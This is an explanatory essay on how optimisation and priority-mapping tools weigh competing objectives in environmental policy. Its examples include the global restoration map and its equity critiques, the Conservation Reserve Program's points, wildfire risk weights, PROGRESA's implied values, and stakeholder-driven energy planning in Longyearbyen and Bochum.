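The cost in the formula has two parts. The first is the profit farmers would give up over 40 years. The team estimated this from crop and livestock prices, assuming that a fifth of the value produced is profit. The second is the cost of the restoration work, adjusted for each country's wages and fertiliser prices.

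Suppose two hectares offer the same ecological benefits and would each cost $2,000 to restore. A smallholder would lose $1,000 of profit on one, and a large commercial farm would lose $4,000 on the other. The smallholder's hectare costs $3,000 in total and the commercial one $6,000, so the smallholder's land gives twice the benefit per dollar and ranks first. The formula has no term for how much a lost dollar matters to the person who loses it. Low wages also raise land's rank, because they make the restoration work cheaper.

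Fleischman, Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people*, argue that policymakers should not use the maps in their current form. They call the choice of objectives a value judgement and object that it leaves out the rights and well-being of the people who live on the land. In their view, the maps could lead to displacement, threaten food supplies and undermine democratic decisions.

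Fleischman and colleagues also argue that commodity prices understate what poor farmers would lose, because many smallholders eat much of what they grow and these prices miss the value of those crops. Farmers without capital tend to have lower yields of commercial crops, which makes their land look cheap. They also often lack secure land rights, so they would find it harder to refuse. Fleischman and colleagues expect the added costs of moving people and changing land rights to be much higher than the value of the lost crop production.

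Fleischman and colleagues' main example is the Indian state of Kerala, most of which the map marks as a priority. Kerala has 33 million people and is known for farms that mix trees and crops, store a lot of carbon and support many species. The model assumes that restoration replaces farming completely, so it can't recommend keeping and improving such a landscape. They point out that restoration can often succeed while people go on using the land.

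### The reply, and what it leaves open

Strassburg and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote in their original paper that the analysis does not cover social equity, cultural priorities or land tenure, and that planning must respect the free, prior and informed preferences of Indigenous peoples and local communities. In their reply to Fleischman and colleagues, quoted by Mongabay, they say that a global analysis could not include such local concerns. They describe the maps as a starting point that was not intended to guide local work directly. They add that well-planned restoration can create jobs and income and strengthen communities.

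In an interview with Mongabay, Fleischman answered that researchers can't control what happens to a map after they publish it. He has studied Indian forest policy for 15 years and says that each new call for more trees produces a new government planting plan, often on land that Indigenous people also claim. Fleischman and colleagues also object to consulting local people only after experts have drawn the map, because those people then have to argue against a decision that powerful institutions have already made. They are predicting harm and do not name anyone who has lost land because of this map, but earlier conservation schemes, including some with formal social safeguards, have displaced people.

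The researchers claimed more in their publicity than in their reply. IIASA's *Pinpointing high impact areas for ecosystem restoration* (2020), a press release from an Austrian research institute, quotes co-author Piero Visconti as promising large benefits "with negligible impacts on food production". He also looked forward to helping countries carry out restoration with similar approaches. The claim about food depends on farmers elsewhere growing more. The team calculated that if farmers closed 75 per cent of the gap between current and attainable yields, they could maintain today's production on less land. Restricting restoration in each country to the land this would free up reduces the benefits by at most 3 per cent. But the famous map doesn't include this restriction, and someone would have to pay for the higher yields.

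A separate dispute is over the model's assumption that all converted land holds 6 tonnes of carbon per hectare in its vegetation. Doelman and Stehfest (2022), in *The risks of overstating the climate benefits of ecosystem restoration*, cited estimates of 97 tonnes for farmland in Indonesia and 46 in Ivory Coast, where farmers often grow crops among trees. Strassburg and colleagues replied that the data behind those estimates do not separate natural vegetation from plantations such as oil palm. When they used finer satellite data to remove patches of natural vegetation from mixed farmland and ran the model again, the carbon total fell by only 4.6 per cent.

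This is reassuring about the total but less so about the map. In the same test, the area of mixed farmland in the plan fell by about half. Some of that land left the plan because it was actually natural vegetation. But the plan still had to restore the same total area, so the model must have chosen other land instead. People who live on mixed farmland are affected far more by these changes in location than by the change in the total.

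### Which countries the map selects

Schultz, Brockington and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing the equity implications of restoration priority maps*, measured how unevenly the burden would fall. They took the map that combines all three objectives and calculated how much of each country's farmland is in the global top 15 per cent:

| Country | Farmland to restore |
|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | 99.6% |
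| Philippines | 96.7% |
| Nepal | 83.9% |
| Indonesia | 82.5% |
| Uganda | 34.1% |
| Brazil | 16.7% |
| India | 12.6% |
| New Zealand | 1.4% |
| United States | 0.1% |
| Germany | Less than 0.1% |

About 85 per cent of the top-priority squares are in the tropics. Schultz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked countries could not give up so much farmland, because their people need the food and the work.

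They then used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with several others. Countries had a larger share of farmland in the top category if they were poorer, more populous or more economically unequal. The share was also larger where more people worked in agriculture, more farms were smaller than 5 hectares or less food was available per person. These are the countries where displacing farming would probably harm livelihoods most.

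A weaker version of the pattern appears within tropical countries. Schultz and colleagues analysed about 837,000 squares, using light at night as a sign of economic development. In an average country, the brightest squares were 14.7 percentage points less likely than the darkest to be a top priority, and the most populated squares were about 10 points more likely than the least populated. Light at night is a poor measure of rural household wealth, so the first figure may reflect the location of towns and industry more than which farmers are poor.

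The analysis doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from the way the model prices land. Tropical forests hold many species and a lot of carbon, so a map that ignored cost would also rank the tropics highly. Running the same regression on the map for biodiversity and climate alone would help separate the two causes. Fleischman and several of his co-authors also worked on this study, but its figures come from the original map and public statistics, so other researchers can check them.

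In *How Social Considerations Improve the Equity and Effectiveness of Ecosystem Restoration*, Löfqvist, Kleinschroth and colleagues combined existing priority maps with population data. They found that about 1.4 billion people live in high-priority areas, and that a disproportionate share of them belong to groups with low scores on the Human Development Index. The 1.4 billion figure is a count of residents, not a forecast of how many would have to move. They also conclude from existing case studies that projects are more likely to succeed, both ecologically and socially, when they fit local people's preferences.

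### Whose fishing counts on the high seas?

A similar problem arises on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, even though nobody lives there. *Promoting equity in the use of algorithms for high seas conservation*, by Chapman, Oestreich and colleagues, examines software that identifies areas to protect while minimising lost fishing. Global data on high seas fishing mostly record the activity of relatively few companies under the flags of a few powerful countries. When a planner uses these data to measure lost fishing, the tool protects those companies' income. A country that doesn't fish on the high seas has no catch to lose, so it has no weight in the calculation.

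Such a country may still have a lot at stake, because fish move between the high seas and coastal waters. Suppose two areas are equally rich in wildlife. Closing the first would cost industrial fleets $10 million a year but raise coastal catches elsewhere by $9 million. Closing the second would cost the fleets $2 million and leave coastal catches unchanged. A tool that counts only the fleets' losses would select the second area for closure. If it also counted coastal catches, it would select the first, because the net cost would be $1 million instead of $2 million.

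Adding coastal catches to the objective may not be enough, however. Chapman and colleagues point out that larger catches might not feed the communities that depend on the fish, and might only make exported seafood cheaper for middle-class consumers abroad. They do not want planners to abandon the software, since they trace the unfairness to the values it optimises rather than to the search method. They propose three changes:

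1. **Objectives:** planners should consult the people affected, especially coastal communities in developing countries, before deciding what the tool will optimise.
2. **Data:** they should include local and Indigenous knowledge, for example about culturally important species that migrate between coastal waters and the high seas, with the continuing consent of the people who provide it. Regional models may suit such knowledge better than global ones.
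3. **Choice of plan:** they should compare many near-optimal plans and examine who gains and who loses under each.

The third change is the easiest to add to existing software, but it depends on the other two. Analysts can't see that a plan harms a coastal village if nobody has collected data on the village. Consultation can also be a formality. Chapman and colleagues describe an agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Inuit organisations demanded a say, and some governments then included Indigenous representatives in their delegations. The agreement set up a research programme that explicitly covers Indigenous knowledge, but it remained unclear how much that knowledge affected the scientific advice.

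They wrote while governments were still negotiating a treaty on high seas biodiversity. Governments adopted it in June 2023, and it entered into force in January 2026. Its parties can now propose protected areas on the high seas, and their conference will decide on the proposals. Any country that uses a priority map to support a proposal will have to defend the map's objectives to governments whose coastal communities depend on the same fish.

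### What a local plan can miss

Some researchers would give up global maps. As Schultz and colleagues summarise the debate, Wyborn and Evans argued in *Conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping* (2021) that such maps can oversimplify decisions and crowd out knowledge of local conditions. Chaplin-Kramer and colleagues replied in 2022 that the maps give local decisions a wider context and help countries coordinate.

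The defenders have a good point that local knowledge can be incomplete. People in a valley may know its wildlife better than any outsider and still not know that a common local frog lives nowhere else. A migratory bird may need wetlands in three countries, and each country could reasonably decide that its own wetland matters less than new housing. The high seas case also supports their argument, because coastal communities can't protect migrating fish by managing coastal waters alone.

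The restoration study roughly estimates what is lost when each place plans separately. If every country restored 15 per cent of its own converted land, the biodiversity benefit would be 28 per cent lower than under the global plan, and the cost 52 per cent higher. The study estimates that the global plan would save roughly 1,000 species, and that equal national shares would save about 280 fewer. If every 5-kilometre square restored 15 per cent, the biodiversity benefit would be 67 per cent lower. These figures assume that the global plan works as intended, which is unlikely if it requires the Philippines to give up nearly all its farmland. Doelman and Stehfest consider equal national shares the more realistic case and think the study should have given it more prominence.

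A global map can also show where money should go without determining who has to give up land. Strassburg and colleagues suggest that international payments, through schemes such as REDD+, could support restoration in priority areas that national targets would miss. REDD+ is a UN-backed scheme that rewards developing countries for reducing deforestation. Fleischman and colleagues reply that REDD+ failed to prevent human rights abuses and the dispossession of Indigenous people despite its social safeguards. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether institutions can compensate people and obtain their consent, and a better objective function or species map can't resolve that question.

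National models can include objectives that a global one leaves out. Strassburg and colleagues report using their framework in Brazil with different criteria for different regions, including water quality in the Atlantic Forest and job creation in the dry Caatinga. *Addressing the urgent climate and biodiversity crisis through strategic ecosystem restoration* (Liévano-Latorre, de Almeida-Rocha and colleagues, 2025) recommends using this kind of modelling in Brazil's restoration decisions. A national team could go further by counting the households on each square or excluding land with disputed ownership, if it had the data and the people concerned agreed with these choices.

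## Who chooses the weights in public programmes, and can hidden ones be recovered?

The researchers who made the global restoration map chose how to weight carbon against biodiversity themselves. In a government programme, a legislature, several agencies, a contractor and a software developer may each decide part of the weighting. Some programmes publish their weights. When a programme does not, economists can sometimes infer which weights would explain its past decisions.

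### Power over the reward and power over the model

In *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) ask who gains influence when agencies let a trained program propose policy. They distinguish three kinds of power. Decision-making power includes choosing a reward that favours one group's interests. Agenda-setting power is deciding what kinds of reward and simulated environment anyone will consider. World-making power is shaping what people take for granted, such as what the program can observe and which actions it can take.

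World-making power is the easiest to overlook. In one of the paper's examples, a program observes the size of a fish stock and sets a yearly quota. Whatever reward officials chose, the program would never produce a plan to close particular areas at particular times, because it can only set a quota.

Chapman and colleagues expect technology companies to gain much of this power, since agencies may come to depend on their platforms even while elected officials keep the final say. They also worry that if a fish stock collapsed under a trained rule, the rule's developer might escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the program would learn.

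Chapman and colleagues wrote when reinforcement learning was still mostly a proposal in this field, and they cite no lawsuit of this kind. Older tools offer a better test of their argument about power, and they accept that most of the problem is older than the technology. The herring models, for instance, could not represent local depletion, however much weight managers might have wanted to give it.

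### Points for retiring farmland

The Conservation Reserve Program pays American landowners a yearly rent to replace crops with grass, trees or other cover for 10 to 15 years. Congress created it in 1985 and caps it at 27 million acres. The Farm Service Agency (2026), which runs the programme within the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), reported that landowners had already enrolled 26.3 million acres, so new offers compete for limited space.

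The agency ranks offers in its general signup by a score called the Environmental Benefits Index. A fact sheet, the Farm Service Agency's *Conservation Reserve Program (CRP)* (2025), gives the points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Wildlife habitat | 0 to 100 |
| Water quality | 0 to 100 |
| Less soil erosion on the farm | 10 to 100 |
| Benefits likely to outlast the contract | 0 to 50 |
| Air quality, including 3 to 10 points for storing carbon | 3 to 45 |
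| Asking for less than the maximum rent | 0 to 25 |
| Low rent per acre | Set after the signup closes |

Each factor is scored on its own scale, which also contains judgments. On the agency's erodibility scale, land at 5 earns 12 points more than land at 0, and land at 17 earns 55 more than land at 12, but land at 21 earns only 8 more than land at 17. Whoever set these points decided that the difference between moderately and highly erodible fields should count for much more than differences among the most erodible ones.

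Because everything ends up as points, the index also works as a price list for landowners:

| Change to an offer | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Top-scoring native grass mix instead of two or three introduced grasses | 40, or 70 in a wildlife priority zone |
| New mixed hardwood trees instead of that native mix | 57 |
| Pollinator habitat on a tenth of the land | At least 20 |
| Rent 10 per cent below the maximum | At least 20 |
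| Rent 15 per cent or more below the maximum | At least 25 |

A landowner can therefore offset leaving out the pollinator habitat by accepting a tenth less rent. These points depend on the percentage discount, so they cost landowners more where rents are higher. DTN's *USDA Wraps Up Competitive CRP Signup* (2026) puts the average yearly rent at $23.31 an acre in Colorado and $53.41 in South Dakota. If the maximum rents equalled these averages, 20 points would cost $2.33 an acre in Colorado and $5.34 in South Dakota. The separate points for low rents per acre may widen the gap. Planting trees has a different drawback, because the land loses its official status as cropland when the contract ends.

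### Who sets the points, and how landowners respond

The Farm Service Agency drew up the wildlife zones after consulting farm, commodity, wildlife and environmental groups, and states identified the water quality zones. After the signup closes, the agency fixes the points for low rent per acre and ranks all the offers. The Secretary of Agriculture then sets the score an offer needs. This timing makes it harder for landowners to aim for the minimum, and it means a politician chooses the cut-off when the competing offers are already known.

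The points can change without obvious public debate. The *Environmental Benefits Index* (1999) fact sheet lists six environmental factors, while the Economic Research Service's *Behind the Data* lists five for the 2004 signup. In 2004 a landowner could earn 20 points by supplying water for wildlife, according to the Farm Service Agency's *Conservation Reserve Program Sign-up 29 Environmental Benefits Index* (2004). By 2025 pollinator habitat was the only enhancement worth 20 points. USDA publishes the 2026 index, *CRP General Signup 66*, as guidance, which generally lacks the force of law. But USDA's rules prevent it from relying on guidance that is missing from its public portal, so it has a strong reason to publish.

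The agency advises landowners who want to score well to choose the highest-scoring plants, offer only the most sensitive parts of their fields and consider a lower rent. These responses mostly serve the programme's aims, but the thresholds also reward changes that do nothing for wildlife. An offer earns the 30 points for a wildlife zone if at least 51 per cent of its acres lie inside the zone and the plants score well enough. If a landowner offers 100 acres, 48 of them inside the zone, withdrawing 10 of the outside acres raises the share to 53 per cent and earns all 30 points, although the zone gains no habitat.

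How much a few points matter depends on the competition. RFD-TV's *USDA Accepts 2.2 Million Acres into 2026 CRP* reports that the USDA accepted most of the nearly 2.5 million acres offered that year. But the figures combine the general signup with two others, and the general signup may have been more competitive.

### Percentages for wildfire

US Forest Service planners use wildfire risk assessments to compare threats to very different things. The *PNW Quantitative Wildfire Risk Assessment Report* (2017) covers Oregon and Washington. At a workshop in November 2016, planners, biologists, mapping analysts and state officials chose six categories of things to value. At another workshop, specialists rated how each would respond to flames of different heights, from −100 to +100. For high-voltage power lines, flames under two feet score +10, because a light fire clears the brush beneath them, and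 flames over twelve feet score −70.

In May 2017, senior officials from the Forest Service, the federal Bureau of Land Management and the two states met to decide how much each category counts:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| People and property | 33% |
| Municipal watersheds | 18% |
| Infrastructure | 18% |
| Timber | 12% |
| Wildlife | 10% |
| Vegetation condition | 9% |

The regional fire planner and resource specialists then divided each percentage among the items within the category. The report mentions no tribal representatives at the May workshop, although the timber category includes commercial forest on the Colville Reservation. Judging by its list of participants, landowners near the forests had no direct say either.

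The officials' percentages don't go straight into the map. Analysts spread each category's weight over all the land where it occurs:

weight per acre = weight of the category ÷ acres mapped

Suppose homes cover 1 million acres and wildlife habitat covers 10 million. An acre of homes then counts 33 times as much as an acre of habitat, not 3.3 times. If biologists map another 10 million acres of habitat, each habitat acre counts half as much, even though no official has changed habitat's 10 per cent weight. The people who maintain the maps can therefore change the trade-off without attending the meeting where the weights are set.

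This adjustment usefully stops a resource from dominating the map merely because it is widespread. But the report also describes the percentages as importance per unit of area, which would make the ratio 3.3. If officials understood the question that way, the calculation may have misrepresented their answers.

Outsiders can work out some of the specialists' judgments from the published figures. High-voltage lines have 40.86 per cent of the infrastructure weight and cover 905,585 acres, while low-voltage lines have 16.79 per cent and cover 743,972 acres. Dividing each share by its acreage shows that the specialists valued an acre of high-voltage line twice as highly as an acre of low-voltage line.

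For a 2023 update, agencies agreed to use one weighting scheme across both states. A memo from Washington's Department of Natural Resources says such schemes should follow priorities already stated in policy and management plans. The update has eight categories, and Oregon Explorer, a public map service, lists agriculture and recreation among them. In the earlier assessment, developed recreation sites and ski areas were part of infrastructure and together had about 0.6 per cent of the total weight. Giving recreation its own category let officials weigh it directly against timber and homes.

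### Contractors and defaults

The wildfire assessments support only part of what Chapman and colleagues say about private companies. Pyrologix, a private firm, modelled how likely and how intense fires would be for the 2023 update, and the earlier assessment used a consultancy's ownership maps to locate private industrial timber. Both firms influenced the facts that went into the calculation, but public officials chose the weights. The concern would be more serious if one company supplied the forecasts, the formula and the weights and kept them all confidential.

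Software can also set the weights when nobody at an agency does. According to its help page, *Quantitative Wildfire Risk Assessment (QWRA) Relative Importance (RI)*, the Interagency Fuel Treatment Decision Support System (IFTDSS), federal software for wildfire planning, counts all resources equally unless the user states their importance. Equal weights for the six categories in Oregon and Washington would have given people and property 17 per cent of the total weight instead of 33, and vegetation condition 17 instead of 9.

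### Working backwards from a decision

When an agency publishes no weights, its decisions still give some evidence of them. Suppose the coastal authority from the earlier example closes North and South to fishing and leaves Middle open, and that it is maximising income plus *w* times the hectares of seagrass protected. Closing South as well as North costs an extra £400,000 a year and protects 50 more hectares, so *w* must be at least £8,000 a hectare. Closing Middle too would cost another £400,000 a year and protect 20 more hectares, so *w* can't be more than £20,000 a hectare.

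One decision gives only a range for the weight, and that range depends on what the authority believed. If officials wrongly thought Middle had only 5 hectares of seagrass, the upper limit rises to £80,000. If they left Middle open because its boat owners threatened to sue, there may be no upper limit. An observer who sees only the closures can't tell which explanation is true.

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) applies the same logic to programmes that rank many people. The same ranking, with poor households first, can result from valuing them more, from valuing everyone equally but expecting the poor to benefit more, or even from valuing the rich more, if the poor benefit enough.

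Their model gives each household a value:

value of helping a household = household's weight × (outcome weights × estimated effects + fixed value of taking part)

The household's weight depends on characteristics such as income and family size. The method then has two main steps:

1. Estimate how much the programme changes each outcome for each kind of household, ideally from a randomised trial.
2. Search for the weights that best explain the ranking. The model treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which a household with a higher value is more likely to come next among those still waiting. A computer finds the weights that make the actual order most likely.

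The second step needs characteristics that affect how much a household benefits but that policymakers had no reason to favour for their own sake. Without them, the weights on households could explain the whole ranking, and researchers could not infer the value placed on outcomes. Björkegren and colleagues use household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. They estimate the uncertainty in their results by repeating both steps many times, randomly reweighting the households each time.

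### What a Mexican welfare ranking implied

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. Officials had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998, and the rest joined in 2000. A comparison of the two groups in November 1999 showed that the payments raised household consumption by roughly 16 per cent and slightly reduced young children's sick days, but had almost no average effect on missed school days.

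The programme ranked families by a poverty score. In the table below, zero means that a characteristic makes no difference, and small values are close to percentages (0.10 is about 10 per cent more weight). The last column comes from a survey of 429 Mexican residents in 2023.

| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' stated weight |
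|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Higher income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Each extra household member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

The ranking put indigenous households well ahead of others, but by less than their much larger gains from the payments would justify, so the method assigns them a lower weight. A policy that valued all households equally, and kept the same estimated values for outcomes, would have given indigenous households a priority of 1.99 instead of 0.61.

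The method can also estimate what other values would have produced. A policymaker who cared only about school attendance would have put richer families first, because their children's attendance responded more, and average missed days would have fallen from 0.169 to 0.146 a month per child. One who cared only about consumption would have raised average consumption by less than 2 per cent. The choice of values therefore affected who received the money far more than the average results.

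Björkegren and colleagues describe the programme's implied values as similar to those the residents stated. The two sets of values agree in direction for three of the four characteristics, but they often differ widely in size, especially for education. The residents' figures for income and household size are also too uncertain to rule out zero, and people in 2023 may not share the priorities of people in 1997.

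### Values, mistakes and pressure

The finding about indigenous households is less secure because it depends on the assumptions and data used. The main analysis assumes that an extra peso matters more to a family that consumes little. The implied weight on indigenous households became positive when the economists dropped that assumption, and also when they used only the list of who was eligible instead of the full ranking. In both cases it remained much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the raw ranking would suggest. The safest conclusion is that greater benefits explain much of the priority indigenous households received, not that the programme disfavoured them.

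The results also depend on which effects are measured. The method gives no weight to unmeasured effects, such as a family's investments, so it can attribute to consumption what officials valued for another reason. Björkegren and colleagues describe a related problem. If officials want to help needy families, but need is hard to measure and those families spend more of the payment on food, the method may indicate that officials value food consumption. These problems matter here because the method attributes about 45 per cent of PROGRESA's value to its effect on consumption, nearly all the rest to taking part, and less than 1 per cent to health and schooling, although official documents emphasised both.

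The score's history also makes it hard to interpret these weights as anyone's intentions. Statisticians first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person. They then found a formula that reproduced this classification from traits such as housing and occupation, and communities reviewed the resulting list. None of these steps involved estimating who would benefit most. The designers of the first score couldn't have used the effects that the analysis relies on, because the trial had not yet measured them.

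Björkegren and colleagues recognise that policymakers may have had different beliefs about a programme's effects, and they claim only to recover values consistent with its decisions. They also suggest using the method on negotiated rankings. The weights would then describe the bargain, which may not match anyone's values. If a well-connected group gained a higher ranking by lobbying, the method would give its members a higher weight, just as it would if officials sincerely thought they deserved more. The ranking alone can't distinguish these two cases, though minutes, drafts and interviews might.

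Such an audit can still be useful before a policy takes effect. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same economists, suggests that a local charity could audit a proposed vaccine plan and bring the results to a public hearing. Officials could then say whether they had intended the implied weights. The charity would need good estimates of who benefits from the vaccine, but not the government's permission. Since the method needs only a ranking and estimated effects, an auditor could also try it on a trained program whose parameters nobody can interpret.

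### What outsiders need to see

An agency could spare outsiders most of this detective work by publishing five things:

| Published item | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Objectives, including any that officials dropped | Whether the tool ignores something that matters |
| Measures, ranges and maps | How much of one good the tool gives up for another |
| Weights, with who chose them and why | Whether they fit the law and stated policy |
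| Rejected plans and their results | What officials gave up by choosing the winner |
| Sensitivity tests | How far a weight must move before another plan wins |

Publishing percentages without the ranges or maps isn't enough, as the wildfire example shows. IFTDSS handles this well. Its *Quantitative Wildfire Risk Assessment (QWRA) Technical Documentation* says that users' downloads include the final weight for each small square of land, after the adjustment for mapped area. The farmland programme's agency could publish the final cost points, the cut-off and the scores of unsuccessful offers without naming the landowners. Outsiders could then work out which land would have been accepted under different points.

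A sensitivity test should look for the weight at which the decision changes. Suppose there is money to clear brush in only one of two forests. In the first, fire threatens losses of 40 to homes and 10 to wildlife. In the second, the losses are 20 and 80. With weights of 33 per cent for homes and 10 per cent for wildlife, the second forest has the higher weighted loss, 14.6 against 14.2, and gets the money. Raising only the weight on homes to above 35 per cent would put the first forest ahead. Officials who settled on 33 per cent in a one-day workshop probably can't defend it to within two points, so they should treat the two forests as tied and look for other reasons to choose.

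For trained programs, Chapman and colleagues also want open code and a record of how developers tuned and trained the program, because repeating the training can be too expensive for outsiders. A program like the one for walleye is quick to train, but an outsider who wanted to try a different reward would still need the simulator as well as the finished rule.

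## Can people choose among plans without stating weights first?

Analysts can put off the question of weights by computing many acceptable plans and letting people choose among them. People then don't have to decide how much a hectare of seagrass is worth before seeing how that value would affect the plan. They also have several plans to consider, whereas outsiders who work out an agency's weights are usually reacting to a plan that somebody has already picked. But someone still decides which plans are acceptable and what people see of them.

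### Searching just below the best score

The usual method is modelling to generate alternatives. It starts from an ordinary optimisation, such as a least-cost energy model, and has three steps:

1. Find the lowest cost of any feasible plan.
2. Choose the slack, ε, which is how far above that cost a plan may go.
3. Make cost a limit instead of the goal, and search for plans that differ as much as possible from the cheapest one and from each other.

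The formula for the third step is:

minimise *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …, subject to cost ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest cost

Each *x* is one part of the plan, such as the amount of wind power in a region. The *w*s only direct the search and don't represent anyone's values, although they look like weights. If *w* is −1 for wind and 0 for everything else, the solver finds the plan with the most wind power that the cost limit allows, and if it is +1 for wind, the solver finds the plan with the least. The analyst repeats the search with many different sets of *w*s and keeps all the results.

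Take the earlier choice between wind power on an unspoilt ridge (£50 a megawatt-hour) and on old industrial land (£51), and add an offshore site at £55. If the country needs 10 million megawatt-hours a year, the cheapest plan uses only the ridge and costs £500 million. The table shows how much each site could supply, in millions of megawatt-hours, as the slack grows:

| Slack | Ridge | Industrial land | Offshore |
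|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% (£5 million) | 5 to 10 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1 |
| 2% (£10 million) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 2 |
| 10% (£50 million) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

With 2 per cent slack, officials can leave the ridge empty. But they can't combine the ranges freely. Putting 2 million megawatt-hours offshore uses up the whole £10 million, so the other 8 million must stay on the ridge.

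Brill (1979) made the original case for the method in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*. Brill argued that models of public problems omit important parts of the problem, so the best plan may be one that the model classes as inferior. Closing only the Middle ground of the bay, where porpoises calve, could be such a plan. Computing the whole Pareto front doesn't help, because the front excludes inferior plans by definition. Brill wanted planners to use optimisation to generate alternatives and stimulate human creativity.

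Researchers applied the method to land use, water and farming before energy. According to Vågerö and colleagues, researchers have rarely shown the resulting plans to real stakeholders.

### Five sliders in Longyearbyen

In Longyearbyen, a town on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, Vågerö and colleagues let people choose among energy plans without stating weights first. The town is about 950 kilometres from the mainland, too far for an affordable power cable, and has replaced its coal plant with diesel generators. The community council and the local energy company had already commissioned an energy model, which the researchers used to compute 56,050 possible systems costing up to 125 per cent more than the cheapest.

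Over five days in March 2024, researchers approached residents in cafés, the library, the university centre and the grocery store. About 5 per cent of the population, 126 people, designed and submitted an energy system, typically in 5 to 20 minutes. Each person used five sliders to set investment in wind power, solar power, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. After every move, the program recalculated how far each slider could go, so people could select only systems that worked and stayed under the cost ceiling.

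The screen showed seven results for each design: total cost, electricity price, heat price, carbon dioxide emissions, vulnerability to disruption, visual impact and land use. For designs between the computed ones, the program estimated the results from similar systems.

The participants resembled the town's population in age, sex and citizenship, but their median income was lower, at 500,000 kroner compared with 779,400 for the town. Builders and hospitality workers were also under-represented.

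Afterwards, 69 per cent said they had prioritised emissions, 49 per cent vulnerability and 47 per cent the electricity price. Only 25 per cent named total cost. Most had invested considerably in solar power and hydrogen storage, which lose out to other technologies in the cheapest system. The choices fitted the stated priorities fairly well. People who said they had prioritised a measure chose systems that did better on it, on average, than the systems other people chose. Heat price was the only exception.

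### Would residents pay 91 per cent more, or 15?

The chosen systems cost a median of 91 per cent more than the cheapest. When the researchers asked the same people how much extra they would accept, the median answer was 15 per cent. (The means were 81 and 26 per cent.)

Vågerö and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Total cost may have felt abstract because the screen didn't show it as a household bill. Residents may also have expected someone else to pay, since the Norwegian government already subsidises the town heavily. If so, the 91 per cent figure is a poor guide to what they would give up themselves.

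The cost ceiling may also have contributed. Suppose extra cost rises in proportion to the distance from the cheapest design. With one slider and a ceiling of 125 per cent extra, 12 per cent of positions cost no more than 15 per cent extra. With five sliders, the share falls to 0.12<sup>5</sup>, or about one design in 40,000, and half of all designs cost at least 109 per cent extra. Real costs are less regular, and residents weren't choosing at random. Still, anyone who moved five sliders with emissions and security in mind would probably get an expensive system unless they kept checking the cost.

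The electricity price on the screen could also mislead residents, because it was a shadow price, the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity after the main investments had been fixed. A town that overbuilds wind, solar and storage can have a low shadow price and a very high total cost. Some residents who wanted cheap electricity may therefore have chosen expensive systems.

The 15 per cent figure comes from a general question, so it doesn't show which priorities people would have sacrificed to stay within that limit. Vågerö and colleagues point out that real energy systems have also differed from the cheapest design, by 9 to 24 per cent in a UK study and by a median of more than 40 per cent in a study of European countries. But those differences include the effects of mistakes and bad forecasts, so they don't show what anyone wanted to pay for.

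The study is good evidence that residents would accept some extra cost for lower emissions and greater security, but not of how much they would accept. A council that needed a figure could repeat the exercise, showing household bills on the screen and giving randomly chosen groups different cost ceilings. If the group with a 50 per cent ceiling chose much cheaper systems, the ceiling would explain part of the 91 per cent.

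### Objectives first, weights last

Bergup and colleagues criticise the Longyearbyen researchers for choosing the measures themselves and inferring preferences mainly from the technologies people selected. In their own method, value-focused modelling to generate alternatives, people still state weights, but only after the plans exist. They tried it on the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, a German campus that uses about as much energy as 12,000 households and aims to eliminate its emissions by 2045.

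The researchers first interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and a climate campaigner, about what mattered to them. They turned the answers into 11 measures, from running costs to the number of lorries on campus. For nearly every measure, they identified the technologies that raise it most and those that raise it least. They then searched for plans that used as much or as little of each group as possible, with slack of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. This produced 691 plans, including the cheapest plan and some from a conventional search.

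Twelve of the 16 people returned for a second interview, and two of them answered jointly, which left 11 sets of preferences. They gave swing weights, which suit this order because people can see the actual range of each measure before weighting it. Most would not let good results on one objective fully make up for bad results on another, so the researchers used a scoring formula close to the geometric mean.

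No plan was in every stakeholder's top tenth. They agreed more about individual heat sources:

| Heat source | Stakeholders' top-ranked plans |
|---|---|
| Deep geothermal plant, waste heat from the data centre | Always at full output, for all 11 |
| Plant burning biological waste, pellet boilers, groundwater heat pumps | Always present for about eight, though in different amounts |
| Air-source heat pumps, biomethane boilers | Common for some, rare or absent for others |

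Two stakeholders who worried about volatile prices avoided electric heating and favoured pellets. Another, who wanted low investment costs, favoured biomethane boilers. People with similar rankings often came from different parts of the university, so a committee with one member per department might not cover the range of views.

The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder, which still put it in everyone's top third. Many plans had similar scores, and ranks also depend on how many near-copies of each plan the search produces. A plan could miss someone's top tenth because 69 slightly better versions of another plan had filled it. The lack of a shared favourite is therefore weaker evidence of conflict than it appears, and the agreement on geothermal and waste heat is more useful to the university.

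The search also produced artefacts. A solver told to maximise the capacity of certain plants, with money to spare, will build plants that never run. This happened in some plans with more than 5 per cent slack and greatly inflated their investment costs and staffing. Bergup and colleagues left these plans out of their chart of the results. However, they describe taking the ranges for the weighting from all 691 plans. If the idle plants were included, stakeholders were weighing an investment range that was partly unreal. (A related fault, plans that cost more without being any more different, required a change to the formula.)

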